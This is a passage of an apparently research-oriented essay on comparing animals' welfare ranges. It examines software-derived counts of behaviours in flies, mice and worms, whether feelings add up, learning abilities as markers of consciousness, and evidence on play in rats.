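Software can count an animal's behaviors from video instead of relying on an observer's judgment. *Measuring behavior across scales* (Berman, 2018) lays out the usual steps. The software extracts the animal's posture from each frame, describes how the posture changes over time, and groups similar movements together, with each group counted as one behavior.

In *Mapping the stereotyped behaviour of freely moving fruit flies* (2014), Berman, Choi and colleagues filmed 59 male flies, one at a time, for an hour each at 100 frames per second. Their software cut the fly out of each frame, turned it to face a standard direction, and compressed the image from 40,000 pixels to 50 numbers, which captured about 93% of the variation between images.

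A single posture doesn't identify a behavior, because a fly may raise a leg to walk or to groom. The software therefore measured how strongly each of the 50 numbers was oscillating at each of 25 frequencies, from 1 to 50 cycles per second. The resulting 1,250 numbers for each moment describe the fly's movement as well as its posture.

Berman and colleagues next placed each moment as a point on a flat map, so that moments of similar movement landed close together. They blurred the points into a landscape that was high wherever flies spent a lot of time, then divided it along the valleys into 122 regions with one peak each. In the clips from each region, the flies were doing one recognizable thing, such as running, grooming the front legs or extending the proboscis. More than 50 of the 59 flies visited 104 of the regions, and the other 18 regions made up less than 3% of activity.

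The flies tended to stay near a peak for between a twentieth of a second and 25 seconds, then move quickly to another. This is good evidence that flies have separate, repeatable actions. But they performed these actions only about half the time, and the rest of their movement fell between the peaks.

The best-known count for mice comes from Wiltschko and colleagues (2015), whose work Gris, Coutu and Gris (2017) review in *Supervised and Unsupervised Learning Technology in the Study of Rodent Behavior*. They filmed male mice in a round arena from above with a 3D camera. Their software treats each kind of movement as a rule for predicting the mouse's next posture from its last few, and infers when the mouse switches from one rule to another. A mouse switched about every 350 milliseconds on average, and 65 kinds of movement accounted for 99% of its behavior.

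Nematode worms have no legs, so their posture is close to a single curve. In *Changes in Postural Syntax Characterize Sensory Modulation and Natural Variation*, Schwarz, Branicky and colleagues (2015) approximated that curve with 90 template shapes, which accounted for 82% of the variation in posture. They stopped at 90 because adding more improved the fit only slightly. They then recorded crawling as a sequence of templates and counted the different three-template runs.

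If the same template can't come twice in a row, 90 templates allow 90 × 89 × 89 = 712,890 runs of three. The worms used some runs far more than others, and the most common 1% made up about a third of what they did. But after 14 hours of recordings pooled from many worms, a run not yet seen in any worm still appeared about every 12 seconds.

### Why the fly outranks the mouse

| Animal | What the number counts | Count |
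|---|---|---|
| Ant worker | Kinds of act on an observer's list | 27 |
| Playing child | Kinds of act on an observer's list | 111 |
| Rhesus monkey | Kinds of act on an observer's list | 120 |
| Mouse | Movement modules found by software | 65 |
| Fruit fly | Peaks on a map of movement | 122 |
| Nematode worm | Template postures | 90 |
| Nematode worm | Runs of three postures | Still rising after 14 hours |

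At face value, a fruit fly has almost twice as many distinct behaviors as a mouse, and slightly more than a rhesus monkey. A worm has the most if we count its runs of postures. If welfare range were proportional to the number of behaviors, we should worry more about a fly than about a mouse. But other things also affect the counts, and we should examine them before accepting that conclusion.

The count depends partly on how finely the researcher divides the behavior. Berman and colleagues' map of fly behavior divides running into at least seven gaits, which differ in speed and leg movements. An observer would probably record them all as "running", which would lower the fly's total from 122 to 116. Blurring the map more would have merged neighboring peaks and lowered the total further. Finer divisions can also raise a count. Gris and colleagues point out that a mouse can rear up in many ways,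 which researchers usually count as one behavior, though one commercial program separates three.

Some software sorts behavior into a number of groups that researchers set in advance. *MICE* (2026), which introduces a model of mouse behavior, sets the number at 50. Fixing the number is sensible for comparing methods on the same recordings, but the program would also produce 50 groups from recordings of a worm. When programs determine the number automatically, their results don't match human labels. *Learning When Visual Context Matters for Mouse Behavior Analysis* (2026) compares several such programs on recordings of three mice together. Two of the programs switched categories many times within what human labelers had marked as one bout of chasing or huddling.

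*From eye to AI* (2025), a review of methods for studying rodent social behavior, describes a program called LISBET that sorts the same recordings several times, each time into a different number of states, then merges similar states. This makes the count less dependent on one arbitrary setting, but someone still has to decide how similar states must be to be merged.

There may be no correct number of distinct behaviors. *Learning Reusable Behavioral Motifs for Continuous Animal Behavior Modeling* (Wang, Ke and colleagues, 2025) treats behavior as a changing blend of movement patterns, with no sharp boundaries between behaviors. This description fits the half of a fly's time that falls between the peaks better than a list of distinct behaviors does.

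Movement can also be measured without dividing it into separate behaviors. In *Mapping the developmental structure of stereotyped and individual-unique behavioral spaces*, Harel, Ali Nasser and Stern (2024) filmed worms continuously from hatching to adulthood and counted the independent dimensions needed to describe ten seconds of movement. The average rose from 5.7 in the first larval stage to 15.6 in adults. This more likely reflects movement becoming more varied as the body matures than a worm's welfare range nearly tripling in two and a half days. Adults are also about five times as long as new larvae, which may make their fine bends easier to film.

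The surroundings affect the count just as much. Berman and colleagues kept their flies under a plastic dome 2 millimeters high, so they couldn't fly or jump. Each fly was alone, so it couldn't court or fight. The mice in the round arena had no nest to build or pups to look after. If companions are added, the software also has to take account of them. *MICE* notes that a widely used program for sorting mouse movement analyzes one animal's posture at a time, although most of the behaviors that researchers label, such as attacking, mounting and sniffing, involve two.

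The length of recording also matters, more for some units than for others. Wilson and Fagen had seen almost every kind of act after 51 hours, while Schwarz and colleagues were still far from having seen every posture run after 14 hours. This doesn't make the worm's behavior richer than the ant's, because three successive body shapes are a far smaller unit than "feed larva solid food", and there are many more ways to combine them.

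Finally, a body with more moving parts gives the software more differences to find. Berman describes a fly as having six legs with two joints each and two wings that can each move in three ways, so at least 18 things can vary. A worm's centerline, by contrast, describes nearly all of its movement. Even if each of the fly's 12 leg joints could only be bent or straight, they would allow 2¹² = 4,096 postures, though flies use only a small part of what their bodies allow.

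A fair comparison would need one rule for what counts as a behavior, recordings in the full range of situations each animal meets in the wild, and enough hours of recording that new behaviors had become equally rare for each animal. Researchers have come close to this only for closely related species. Hernández, Rivera and colleagues (2021), in *A framework for studying behavioral evolution by reconstructing ancestral repertoires*, filmed 561 male flies from six species in the same kind of arena and mapped their behavior onto the same 134 regions. They could usually tell a fly's species from how it divided its time among the regions. The species differed mainly in how often they did things rather than in the size of their repertoires.

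Counting by a single rule is the hardest requirement to meet for animals as different as a fly and a mouse. Wilson and Fagen thought that two observers of the same species could translate between their lists, because the acts on one list would correspond to those on the other, even if one observer split a single act into three. But they expected serious conceptual problems in comparing radically different species. Biologists don't even agree on a definition of behavior. Levitis and colleagues (2009) found that published definitions contradict each other on basic matters, such as whether deliberately doing nothing is a behavior. The answer determines whether freezing in fear counts as one of a rat's behaviors.

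### From behaviors to feelings

Even if we had a fair count of behaviors for each species, we would need to make two assumptions to compare their welfare ranges. The first is that an animal with more behaviors has more kinds of feeling, and the second is that an animal with more kinds of feeling has a wider welfare range.

The idea that feelings evolved to steer what animals do somewhat supports the link from behaviors to feelings. Hunger and fear might be enough for an animal that only feeds and flees, but an animal that also fights rivals, courts mates, raises young and plays could use more kinds of feelings. Rethink Priorities accordingly treats parental care as some evidence of the range of emotional states an animal can have.

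But most of the behaviors in these counts don't require a separate feeling. A fly that runs faster needn't feel anything new. Male flies add a kick of the middle leg when they groom the left wing, and females don't, but nobody would infer that males have a feeling that females lack. One feeling can also produce different behaviors, as when a frightened rat freezes in one place and runs in another. And one behavior can come from different feelings, since an animal may run toward food or away from a predator. Wilson and Fagen remark that social insects reuse the same signals and responses for different purposes, so a count of acts could also understate the variety of an ant's motives.

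Their male ants show how badly the inference can fail. In the nest, males showed only two behaviors, grooming themselves and exchanging regurgitated food with workers, while workers showed 27. If the number of behaviors measured capacity for feeling, a male would have a small fraction of a worker's emotional life. The simpler explanation is that males have almost no work to do in the nest. Wilson and Fagen also watched a rare ant that was part worker and part male. It had both kinds of antenna, and when it groomed nestmates it used mainly the worker one. The number of its behaviors depended partly on which parts of its body and nervous system were male and which were female, but we have no reason to think that the intensity of its worst experience did.

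Counting motives instead of movements would make the count look much more like evidence about feelings, but we would have to decide which behaviors come from the same inner state. Ten of the ants' 27 acts are forms of brood care, such as carrying eggs, licking larvae and helping new adults emerge from the pupal stage, and we might count these as one motive. The fly's gaits would also count as one motive, or none. An observer can group behaviors this way fairly well for rats, whose emotions resemble ours in many ways. For worms and flies, we would already need to know what the count was meant to reveal about their inner states.

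### Whether bad feelings add up

Whether having more kinds of feeling gives an animal a wider welfare range depends on whether feelings add up when it has several at once. Rethink Priorities gives the example of pain and shame. Suppose an animal's worst possible pain is −10 and its worst possible shame is −4. If the two add up, its worst possible state is −14. If they don't, its worst possible state is −10, the same as for an otherwise identical animal that can't feel shame.

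Everyday experience suggests that feelings sometimes add up, since being ill and lonely is worse than just being ill. But the welfare range depends on the extremes, where feelings may combine differently. Rethink Priorities raises the possibility that the worst pain takes up all of an animal's attention, so that it can't also feel shame or anything else. Someone could consistently hold that a mild headache and mild embarrassment add up, but that embarrassment doesn't make a person whose limb is being crushed any worse off.

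On that view, the variety of an animal's feelings greatly affects how well it is actually doing, but not its welfare range. A caged hen who is sore, frightened and unable to nest may be worse off than one who is only sore, if none of these states is so extreme that it keeps her from feeling the others.

There is little evidence from animals. The hungry chickens in the previous section hardly showed their joint pain, as we would expect if one strong state can crowd out another, but they may have felt the pain without showing it. Experiments on people could help with mild feelings, since people can report whether two pains at once are worse than either alone, but no ethical experiment could test extreme ones.

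Even if feelings add up, only those that can occur together contribute. An animal probably can't be bored and terrified at the same moment, so counting every kind of feeling it ever has would overstate how much the variety adds.

Rethink Priorities is skeptical that bad feelings add up but isn't certain, so it gives some weight to the breadth of an animal's emotional life. Suppose we think there is a 20% chance that feelings add up. In the example of pain and shame, the expected worst state is 0.2 × −14 + 0.8 × −10 = −10.8, so the capacity for shame makes it only 8% worse. But suppose an animal has ten bad feelings that can all occur together, and each can reach −10. If they add up, its worst state is −100, so the expected value is 0.2 × −100 + 0.8 × −10 = −28. This is nearly triple the −10 we would get if we ruled out adding, even though we think that feelings probably don't add up. With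 a 2% chance instead, the estimate would be −11.8. If an animal has enough different feelings, the estimate depends more on this probability than on anything researchers have observed about the animal.

Variety could also matter even if an animal's feelings don't add together. Rethink Priorities notes that pain isn't obviously the worst thing an animal can feel, and each further kind of feeling is another chance for one to be more intense than pain. If we knew nothing about how intense each kind could get, we might treat its peak as equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 10. With *n* kinds of feeling, the highest peak would then average 10 × *n* ÷ (*n* + 1). That is 8.3 for five kinds and 9.1 for ten, so doubling the variety from five to ten raises the average intensity of the worst feeling by only about 9%.

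The effect shrinks further as the numbers grow. If every entry in the software counts came with its own kind of bad feeling, a far stronger assumption than the evidence supports, the mouse's 65 would give an average worst state of 9.85 and the fly's 122 would give 9.92. If feelings don't add up, having almost twice as many behaviors as the mouse would increase how bad the fly's life can get by less than 1%.

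## Flexible learning

Animals also change their behavior with experience, which a list of their behaviors leaves out. If Damasio and Carvalho are right that feelings help animals learn, an animal that can learn harder things may get more use out of its feelings and have a wider range of them. The kinds of learning that researchers treat as indicators are, roughly from easiest to hardest, habituation, simple association, association across a gap in time, reversal learning, and what Ginsburg and Jablonka call unlimited associative learning.

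### Habituation and simple association

Habituation is a decline in an animal's response to something that keeps happening and doesn't matter. When an experimenter taps a dish of nematodes, the worms briefly back up. Siu, Kokan and Rankin (2026), in *Neuropeptides Are Involved in Elicited Reversal Speed Plasticity in C. elegans*, found that with repeated taps the worms back up more slowly, mainly at the start of each retreat. Insects and rodents habituate too, so habituation is little help in distinguishing species.

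In simple association, an animal learns that one thing predicts another. Cohen and Rabinowitch (2024), in *Resolving transitions between distinct phases of memory consolidation at high resolution*, put worms for 15 minutes in a solution of hydrochloric acid and diacetyl, the food odor from the barrier experiments. Afterwards, these worms were much less attracted to diacetyl than worms exposed to only the acid or only the odor. The odor alone also reduced the attraction slightly, but that effect disappeared within an hour, while the learned change lasted at least four hours.

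Honey bees learn in a similar way. In *Aversive Learning in Honeybees Revealed by the Olfactory Conditioning*, researchers fixed bees in metal holders, blew an odor over their antennae for five seconds and gave them a two-second shock of 7.5 volts. A shocked bee extends its sting, and the bees learned to extend it in response to the odor.

### Association across a gap

In trace conditioning, the cue ends before the outcome begins, so the animal has to keep some trace of the cue during the gap. *Trace conditioning in insects* gives the example of someone who drinks too much tequila, wakes up with a headache, and feels sick the next time they smell tequila.

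Much of the interest in trace conditioning comes from an experiment on people by Clark and Squire, which *Fishnition* describes. The researchers played a tone, paused briefly, and then delivered a puff of air. Participants learned to blink at the tone only if they could report that it predicted the puff. If trace conditioning requires awareness in people, it might be a marker of awareness in other animals.

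Mice can learn to link a neutral cue with something unpleasant that follows a few seconds, or even tens of seconds, later, as Manjarrez reports in *Unexpected Brain Strategy Links Two Events Separated by Time*. Honey bees have learned to expect sugar about five seconds after an odor, but *The search for invertebrate consciousness* notes that some odor may still have been there when the sugar arrived. There was also no evidence that the bees had learned how long the gap was, whereas Clark and Squire's participants had to time their blinks. In *Trace conditioning*, Rivi, Ponkshe and colleagues (2026) describe later work by Paoli and colleagues as clearly demonstrating that bees can time their response to when the sugar is due. They also describe experiments in which puffs of air during the gap impaired learning in fruit flies, which suggests that the flies had to keep attending to the cue after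 it was gone.

The evidence for worms is weaker. In *Appetitive Olfactory Learning and Long-Term Associative Memory in Caenorhabditis elegans*, Nishijima and Maruyama (2017) exposed worms to 1-nonanol, an odor that worms avoid, and then dipped them briefly in potassium chloride, which attracts them. After eight rounds, ten minutes apart, the worms moved toward the odor. They also tried gaps of up to two minutes between the odor and the dip, washing the worms during the gap. With a two-minute gap, the worms behaved like untrained ones. Rivi and colleagues cite the experiment as evidence that worms can learn an association across a gap of seconds.

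Lee and Horvitz (2021), in *C. elegans Can Learn To Associate a Temporally Precise Delivery*, paired a neutral odor with harmful light. The worms learned to back away from the odor even when it did not overlap with the light, though the memory faded within minutes. Lee and Horvitz have described this only in a short conference abstract, which does not give the length of the gap between the odor and the light.

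### Reversal learning

To test reversal learning, an experimenter trains an animal to choose one of two options for a reward, then switches the reward to the other option. *Neural Circuits Underlying Behavioral Flexibility* explains why this is harder than losing a habit that no longer brings a reward. The reward is still available, but the animal can get it only by choosing the option it has learned to ignore.

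In *δ2-Protocadherins organize parallel indirect basal ganglia circuits*, mice learned which of two images brought a reward, and then the experimenters switched the reward to the other image. At first the mice chose correctly only about 20% of the time, below the 50% expected from guessing, because they kept choosing the image that used to be rewarded. Their accuracy rose gradually with training.

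Fruit flies can reverse what they have learned about odors and sights, and both abilities depend on an inhibitory neuron that branches throughout the mushroom body, a center for learning in the insect brain. Animals often learn the new rule faster than they learned the original one, according to *Basic reversal-learning capacity in flies suggests rudiments of complex cognition*. This suggests that the first round teaches them something more general than which option was good.

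### Unlimited associative learning

Suppose a young bird gets stung by a wasp. If it has unlimited associative learning, it can learn to avoid a combination of features, such as black and yellow stripes with a buzz and a particular smell, even if the combination meant nothing to it before. It can learn this even if the wasp was out of sight before the pain began. It can then use what it learned about wasps to learn about something else, such as the kind of nest they come from, which psychologists call second-order conditioning. And if the wasp-like insects in its area turn out to be harmless mimics, it can quickly learn to stop avoiding them.

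In *Unlimited Associative Learning and the origins of consciousness*, Birch, Ginsburg and Jablonka (2020) list five abilities involved in unlimited associative learning: learning about compound cues, learning about novel cues, linking a cue to an outcome that comes after a delay, second-order conditioning, and quickly revising how good or bad something is. They call this learning unlimited because it allows far more associations than any animal could form in its lifetime.

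Their reason for treating it as a sign of consciousness comes from research on the origin of life. Biologists disagree about what life is, but they largely agree on a list of features that together would be enough for it, such as metabolism, growth and a boundary. The chemist Tibor Gánti looked for one detectable ability that requires all these features and chose the ability to produce lineages that can vary without practical limit.

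Birch and colleagues likewise list eight features that they think most researchers would accept as together enough for consciousness in a living thing. These include binding separate features into whole objects, selective attention, holding information over time, a system for evaluating things, and distinguishing oneself from the world. They argue that unlimited associative learning requires all eight. For example, the bird couldn't learn about a striped, buzzing thing without binding its features, and it couldn't learn the results of its own actions without distinguishing those actions from things that merely happen to it.

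The argument depends on how much of each feature the learning requires. Birch and colleagues say it requires "some basic form" of most of them, but researchers who agree that the eight features are enough for consciousness may have richer forms in mind, like those in humans. Philosophers who think a conscious animal must represent its own mental states reject the list.

Birch and colleagues also allow that an animal without unlimited associative learning might still be conscious. They limit their claim to abilities that evolved in living things, because people might build a machine that learns this way without the eight features.

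When they wrote, nobody had tested all of these abilities together in any animal. Researchers had found them separately in rats, rabbits, pigeons and goldfish, but hadn't tested, for instance, second-order conditioning with compound cues and a time gap.

Researchers have shown second-order conditioning in fruit flies, rats and humans, according to *Parabrachial Calca neurons mediate second-order conditioning*. In *Hierarchical architecture of dopaminergic circuits enables second-order conditioning in Drosophila*, flies learned to associate one odor with sugar. A day later, the experimenters gave them 20 seconds of a new odor followed by 10 seconds of the sugar-linked one. After five such sessions, the flies preferred the new odor, which had never come with sugar. The preference lasted less than a day. Adult flies and bees can also learn that two cues go together before either has led to anything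 good or bad, according to *Cognitive limits of larval Drosophila*.

### Where a worm's learning stops

Ginsburg and Jablonka conjectured that unlimited associative learning exists in most vertebrates, in octopuses, squid and cuttlefish, and in some arthropods, including honey bees and fruit flies, but not in nematodes. Some later evidence goes against this conjecture. After teaching the nematode *C. elegans* to associate diacetyl with acid, Cohen and Rabinowitch gave the worms diacetyl together with a second attractive odor, isoamyl alcohol. The worms became less attracted to isoamyl alcohol as well, although it had never been paired with acid. Worms that missed any part of the training changed less. This was the first report of second-order conditioning in the species.

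Merritt, Melkis and colleagues (2019), in *Analysis of Mutants Suggests Kamin Blocking in C. elegans*, had already found that worms show blocking, in which an animal that has learned one reliable cue learns less about a second cue presented with it. Worms can also form good or bad associations with the same odor. *Principles for coding associative memories in a compact neural network* reports producing both kinds with butanone, in short-term and long-term forms.

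There is still no good evidence that worms can learn about a new combination of features as such. A suitable test would reward two odors together but neither alone, so that a worm could succeed only by treating the pair as distinct. The second-order experiment also used odors that worms already like, so the worms were changing an inborn preference rather than giving value to something that had none. Lee and Horvitz's experiment, which used a neutral odor, comes closer to showing the latter. There also does not seem to be a standard reversal experiment, in which the same worms learn to choose between two cues and then have to switch.

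On present evidence, a worm can associate single cues with good or bad outcomes, chain two such associations together, and perhaps link a cue to an outcome that comes seconds later. Even some of its simpler learning is hard to reproduce. In *Associative learning by C. elegans is variable*, worms that had met butanone while starving consistently avoided it in early trials. In seven later trials the effect varied widely and sometimes reversed, and changing the agar, the researcher and the worms did not restore the original result. Most research on what worms learn to avoid has used starvation rather than injury, as *Fear conditioning in invertebrates* points out, so it is weak evidence on whether worms learn from anything like pain.

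### Scoring learning by degrees

Rethink Priorities rated how likely each species was to have an ability, but acknowledges that a better table would record how much of the ability each species has. For example, some animals need fewer trials than others to learn to stop making a response that is no longer rewarded, and some stop more quickly once they have learned to.

Repeated reversals can be scored on a graded scale because there is a best possible result. An animal can't know that the options have been swapped until it gets one wrong, so a perfect performer makes one error after each swap, as *Reconsideration of Serial Visual Reversal Learning in Octopus (Octopus vulgaris)* explains. We can score an animal as 1 divided by its number of errors. The table compares two invented animals.

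| | Animal A | Animal B |
|---|---|---|
| Trials to learn the original rule | 30 | 30 |
| Errors after the first swap | 12 | 12 |
| Errors after the fifth swap | 2 | 10 |
| Reversal learning present? | Yes | Yes |
| Graded score (1 ÷ errors after the fifth swap) | 0.5 | 0.1 |

The two animals would look equal in a table of abilities marked present or absent, and also in a score based on the first swap. Only the fifth swap shows that A has learned the rule can change, while B more or less starts again each time. A's score is five times B's, but there is no reason to think its welfare range is also five times as large. The score measures learning, and converting it into an amount of feeling would require a further assumption.

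A single total can also hide which part of a task an animal has trouble with. In the mouse experiment, mice that lacked a protein called Pcdh17 in certain cells made more errors than normal mice early in the reversal, when they still had to give up the old image, but caught up later. Both groups needed about the same number of trials and made about the same number of errors overall, so the totals alone would not have shown the difference.

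The choice of task can also affect how species rank. A mouse may switch quickly between two odors but slowly between two pictures. Pond snails can link a taste to something noxious that comes minutes or even hours later, a much longer gap than in typical experiments with mice, but this doesn't show that snails are better learners in general. A fair comparison would test each animal with cues it perceives easily and rewards it wants, then compare its learning after each reversal with its own first round of learning.

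### From better learning to stronger feelings

Suppose that pain is a teaching signal. An animal that only learns to avoid one or two dangers might manage with a signal that is either on or off, but an animal that learns about hundreds of things, and keeps revising what it has learned, needs to distinguish a scratch from a serious wound. Otherwise it would learn to avoid both equally strongly. Natural selection may therefore have given better learners a wider range between the mildest pain they can feel and the worst.

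This makes sense, but an animal could also gain those distinctions by dividing the same range more finely, as on the compression hypothesis. Better learners may also feel bad more often. A rat that has learned that a tone comes 20 seconds before a shock can spend those 20 seconds afraid, while an animal that can't learn the connection is spared that fear. This increases how much the rat suffers over its life, but not necessarily how bad its worst moment can be.

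People also learn some things without awareness, so learning can improve without any feeling. *In Search of the Origins of Consciousness* cites experiments in which people learned to fear things they had not consciously perceived. Birch and colleagues accept that simple learning can be unconscious but predict that harder kinds can't be. If experimenters hide a cue from a person's awareness, for example by flashing another image straight after it, the person may still learn a simple association but should fail at trace conditioning, second-order conditioning and rapid revision. They predict the same for people with blindsight, who have lost conscious vision in part of the visual field but can still respond to things there.

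The results for trace conditioning are mixed. Contrary to Clark and Squire's finding, *Fishnition* reports successful trace conditioning with hidden cues and in patients in a vegetative state. Some of those patients may have been conscious without being able to show it, but the results with hidden cues are harder to explain away. Clark and Squire's result is also less relevant to feeling than it first appears, because the participants who failed to learn presumably still heard the tone and felt the puff, but didn't know the two were connected. Defenders of the theory can fairly reply that nobody has shown the full set of abilities without awareness, but trace conditioning by itself is still weak evidence.

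Even nerve tissue cut off from the brain can learn. In 1962 the biologist Adrian Horridge reported that headless insects learned to keep a leg raised when lowering it brought a shock. James Grau and his colleagues later found the same in rats after cutting the spinal cord between the brain and the part that controls the hind legs. Rats that received the same shocks regardless of leg position did not learn to hold the leg up.

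The best reply is that a severed spinal cord shows only simple learning, with no arbitrary cue, no gap and no reversal, so we should give credit only for the harder kinds. Another reply is that learning that is unfelt in a severed cord may be felt in a whole animal. Jablonka and Ginsburg (2025), in *Consciousness*, make a similar point about the knee-jerk reflex, which people feel when the signal reaches an active brain but which still works when the spinal cord is cut off from the brain. But if the learning happens equally well without feeling, it doesn't require feeling, as the argument from learning to welfare range assumes it does.

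Learning ability might also measure intelligence rather than feeling. Few people would infer that a quick student feels a burn more than a slow one. Honey bees from the same colony differ in whether and how fast they learn an odor, according to *Octopamine and tyramine dynamics predict learning rate phenotypes during associative conditioning*, but it would be strange to conclude that the quick ones can suffer more. Lee and Horvitz found that mutant worms with defective serotonin signaling learned faster and more consistently than normal worms, and we have no reason to think the mutation widened their welfare range. Human babies can't yet do much of what makes up unlimited associative learning, but Jablonka and Ginsburg still regard them as conscious because their brains have the architecture that evolved for such learning.

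Someone could reply that these are differences between individuals, while the argument concerns species, whose feelings natural selection has had a long time to adjust. Learning would also be a more relevant indicator if researchers concentrated on the parts of it that depend on value, such as how quickly an animal stops working for a food that has become unpleasant, rather than on memory or eyesight. But to check whether species that do well on such tests feel more strongly, we would need another measure of how strongly they feel, which would make the tests unnecessary.

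The most damaging objection is that poor learners may need stronger pain, which could reverse the ranking. Suppose an animal avoids fire once its fear reaches 10 units, and each burn adds fear equal to the animal's learning rate times the pain of the burn. A quick learner with a rate of 0.5 learns from one burn that causes 20 units of pain. A slow learner with a rate of 0.1 needs one burn that causes 100 units, or five that cause 20 each. If each burn carries a 10% risk of death, the slow learner has a 90% chance of surviving one burn but only a 59% chance of surviving five. Natural selection might therefore favor stronger pain in slow learners.

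A quick learner with milder pain and a slow learner with stronger pain can both avoid fire after one burn, so watching them learn would not show which feels more pain. It would show only the product of learning rate and pain, much as an animal's choices between heat and sugar show only the relative strength of two feelings.

Jablonka and Ginsburg suggest another reason simpler animals might suffer more. They think excessive suffering was greatest in the first conscious animals, because these animals had become able to learn from partial signs of danger and so reacted to many false alarms. Later animals evolved ways of forgetting that reduced the problem. On this account, the cause was learning too readily rather than too slowly, but a more sophisticated animal could still suffer less.

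The best reply to the argument about slow learners is that natural selection has alternatives to stronger pain. It can make an animal avoid a danger from birth, as worms avoid acid, so that the animal doesn't have to learn to avoid it. Intense pain can also keep an animal from feeding or escaping. These points make it less likely that slow learners generally feel more, but they don't support the original ranking either. An animal that relies on inborn avoidance may have little need for pain in learning, but it may still need pain to make it rest an injured leg, for example, and we can't infer from its ability to learn how strong that pain has to be.

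## Play

Most research on animal feelings concerns pain. Crump, Gibbons and colleagues (2023), in *Is it time for insect researchers to consider their subjects' welfare?*, use eight criteria, all about pain, from nerve endings that detect harm to a preference for painkillers when injured. But a welfare range also includes positive states. Suppose two animals' welfare can fall to −5, but one animal's can rise to 5 and the other's can never get above 0. The first has twice the range, and better housing might give it a good life, whereas the second could at best have a neutral one. Experiments on pain can't distinguish the two animals, but play is one of the few behaviors that might.

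Play also tends to decline under harsh conditions, as Held and Špinka (2011) show in *Animal play and animal welfare*. During a 22-day food shortage, a colony of rhesus monkeys played one-seventeenth as much as before. Young rats that had gone a day without food pinned each other in play a third as often. Free-ranging meerkats that received extra food more than doubled their play.

Animals sometimes play even when their lives are not going well. Kittens play more when their mother gives them less milk and care, perhaps because they will soon have to fend for themselves. In a new pen, piglets from barren pens played more than piglets from enriched ones, perhaps to make up for having played less before.

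### What counts as play

Gordon Burghardt, a psychologist who studies reptiles, proposed five criteria, all of which a behavior must meet before we can confidently call it play. *The Comparative Reach of Play and Brain* (Burghardt, 2010) explains them and gives many cases, some of them borderline.

The behavior must not be fully functional, meaning that some part of it doesn't help the animal survive at the time. Honey bees practice taking off before their first successful flight. This probably helps them fly later, but the criterion excludes only behavior that is useful now, so practice can still count as play.

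One of Burghardt's five criteria for play is that the behavior must be voluntary or rewarding in some way. One large saltwater crocodile repeatedly chased and attacked a ball that a keeper pulled around on a rope. The keeper started the game, and the ball may have looked like prey, so the attacks were not clearly spontaneous. But Burghardt lists several alternatives, including voluntary, intentional, pleasurable and done for its own sake, and meeting one of them is enough. He did not require pleasure because it is hard to establish in a turtle or a fish. An animal can therefore meet all five criteria without anyone having shown that it enjoys the behavior.

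To count as play, a behavior must differ from its serious version, for example by being incomplete, exaggerated or early. Female paper wasps have brief, play-like fights in the months before they compete seriously for territories. The timing meets this criterion, but if the early fights already settle which wasp will dominate, they are serious fights rather than play.

To count as play, a behavior must be repeated, but not rigidly. A caged bear that paces the same path and puts its feet in the same places each time would fail this criterion. *Gills Just Want to Have Fun* describes three cichlid fish that kept trying to knock down a thermometer that righted itself. To decide whether the fish pass, someone has to measure how much their attacks vary.

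Finally, the animal must be healthy, fed and free from serious stress. *Recess* (Akst, 2015) describes a soft-shelled turtle called Pigface, who had lived at the National Zoo in Washington for more than 50 years when Burghardt saw him knocking a basketball around in 1994. Pigface was fed and safe but may well have been bored. Burghardt allows for this because he thinks boredom and other mild stress can encourage play.

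Even with criteria for play, researchers judge some animals more generously than others. Pellis and Pellis observe in *Play Behavior* that we more readily call a behavior play when the animal resembles us. Some researchers dismissed the wrestling of young rats as immature aggression until brain evidence showed otherwise.

### Rats that wrestle, laugh and hide

Young rats start play-fighting at about 15 days old and do it most at about 35 days. One rat goes for another's nape, and the other dodges or rolls onto its back and gets pinned.

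Held and Špinka describe two experiments that tested whether rats find play rewarding. In one, rats had to learn which arm of a T-shaped maze led to a particular companion. Some companions were playful, while others had received drugs that left them friendly but unwilling to play, or neither friendly nor playful. The rats learned these tasks as quickly as they learned to find food, and they preferred the playful companion to the merely friendly one.

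In the other, each rat met a playful partner in whichever of two chambers it had liked less. In its preferred chamber, it met a partner that a drug had made unable to play. Afterwards the rats spent far more time in the chamber they had originally liked less. Both chambers had offered company, so company alone can't explain the change, though the rats may partly have been avoiding a partner that behaved strangely.

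These results show that rats want to play, but wanting and enjoying are different brain processes. Drug studies provide some evidence that rats also enjoy play. Morphine makes rats play more, and naloxone, which blocks opioids, makes them play less. Activating opioid receptors in one part of the brain also makes rats lick their lips and paws more after tasting sugar, a sign that they like it. Play and liking therefore seem to share some brain chemistry.

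Researchers can also play with rats by tickling them. In 2000 Jaak Panksepp and Jeffrey Burgdorf introduced a method that imitates play-fighting. The experimenter touches the back of the rat's neck, then turns the rat over and tickles its belly. Rats respond with calls at about 50 kilohertz, too high for humans to hear. They also make these calls while playing, mating and waiting for food, but when they face predators or pain they call at about 22 kilohertz.

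The response to tickling is the best-replicated finding in this section. In *Rat tickling*, LaFollette, O'Haire and colleagues (2017) found 32 articles reporting 56 experiments, from laboratories in North America, Europe and Asia. Of these experiments, 22 compared tickling with something else, most often minimal handling or stroking. Tickled rats made more of the high calls, approached people more and seemed less anxious. But for most of the experiments, the articles gave too little detail about precautions against bias, such as randomizing the rats.

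*Rat 50 kHz calls reflect graded tickling-induced positive emotion* (Hinchcliffe, Mendl and Robinson, 2020) tested whether the calls track how much a rat likes being tickled. Sixteen male rats each dug for food in four sessions. In two sessions the rat found the food in one material just after 30 seconds of tickling, and in the other two it found the food in a different material without being tickled first. The rats later had to choose between the two materials, and on average preferred the one they had met after tickling. The more a rat had called, the stronger its preference, with a correlation of 0.89, where 1 would be a perfect match. Some rats showed little preference, so apparently not all rats like being tickled.

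Rygula, Pluta and Popik (2012), in *Laughing Rats Are Optimistic*, used a stricter control, in which they held some rats on their backs for 30 seconds without tickling them. The tickled rats that responded with high calls were then more inclined to interpret an ambiguous signal as favorable.

In the most elaborate experiment, rats learned to play hide-and-seek with a person, and the experimenters rewarded them with playful contact instead of food. *The neurobiology of play*, a review, reports that the rats preferred opaque boxes to transparent ones when hiding but not when seeking. This would be expected if they understood that hiding meant not being seen. In a follow-up, researchers housed young rats alone so that the experimenter was their only companion. Since isolation makes rats play more, loneliness may partly explain their enthusiasm.

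The hiding rats also called much less than the seeking rats, according to *Sex differences in 50 kHz call subtypes emitted during tickling-induced playful behaviour*. Hidden rats may be trying to keep quiet, or rats may use the calls partly to coordinate the game. Both are likelier explanations than rats liking seeking much more than hiding, which we would have to conclude if the calls simply measured pleasure. The calls may track pleasure during tickling, but we can't assume they do in other situations.

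### Bumblebees that roll balls

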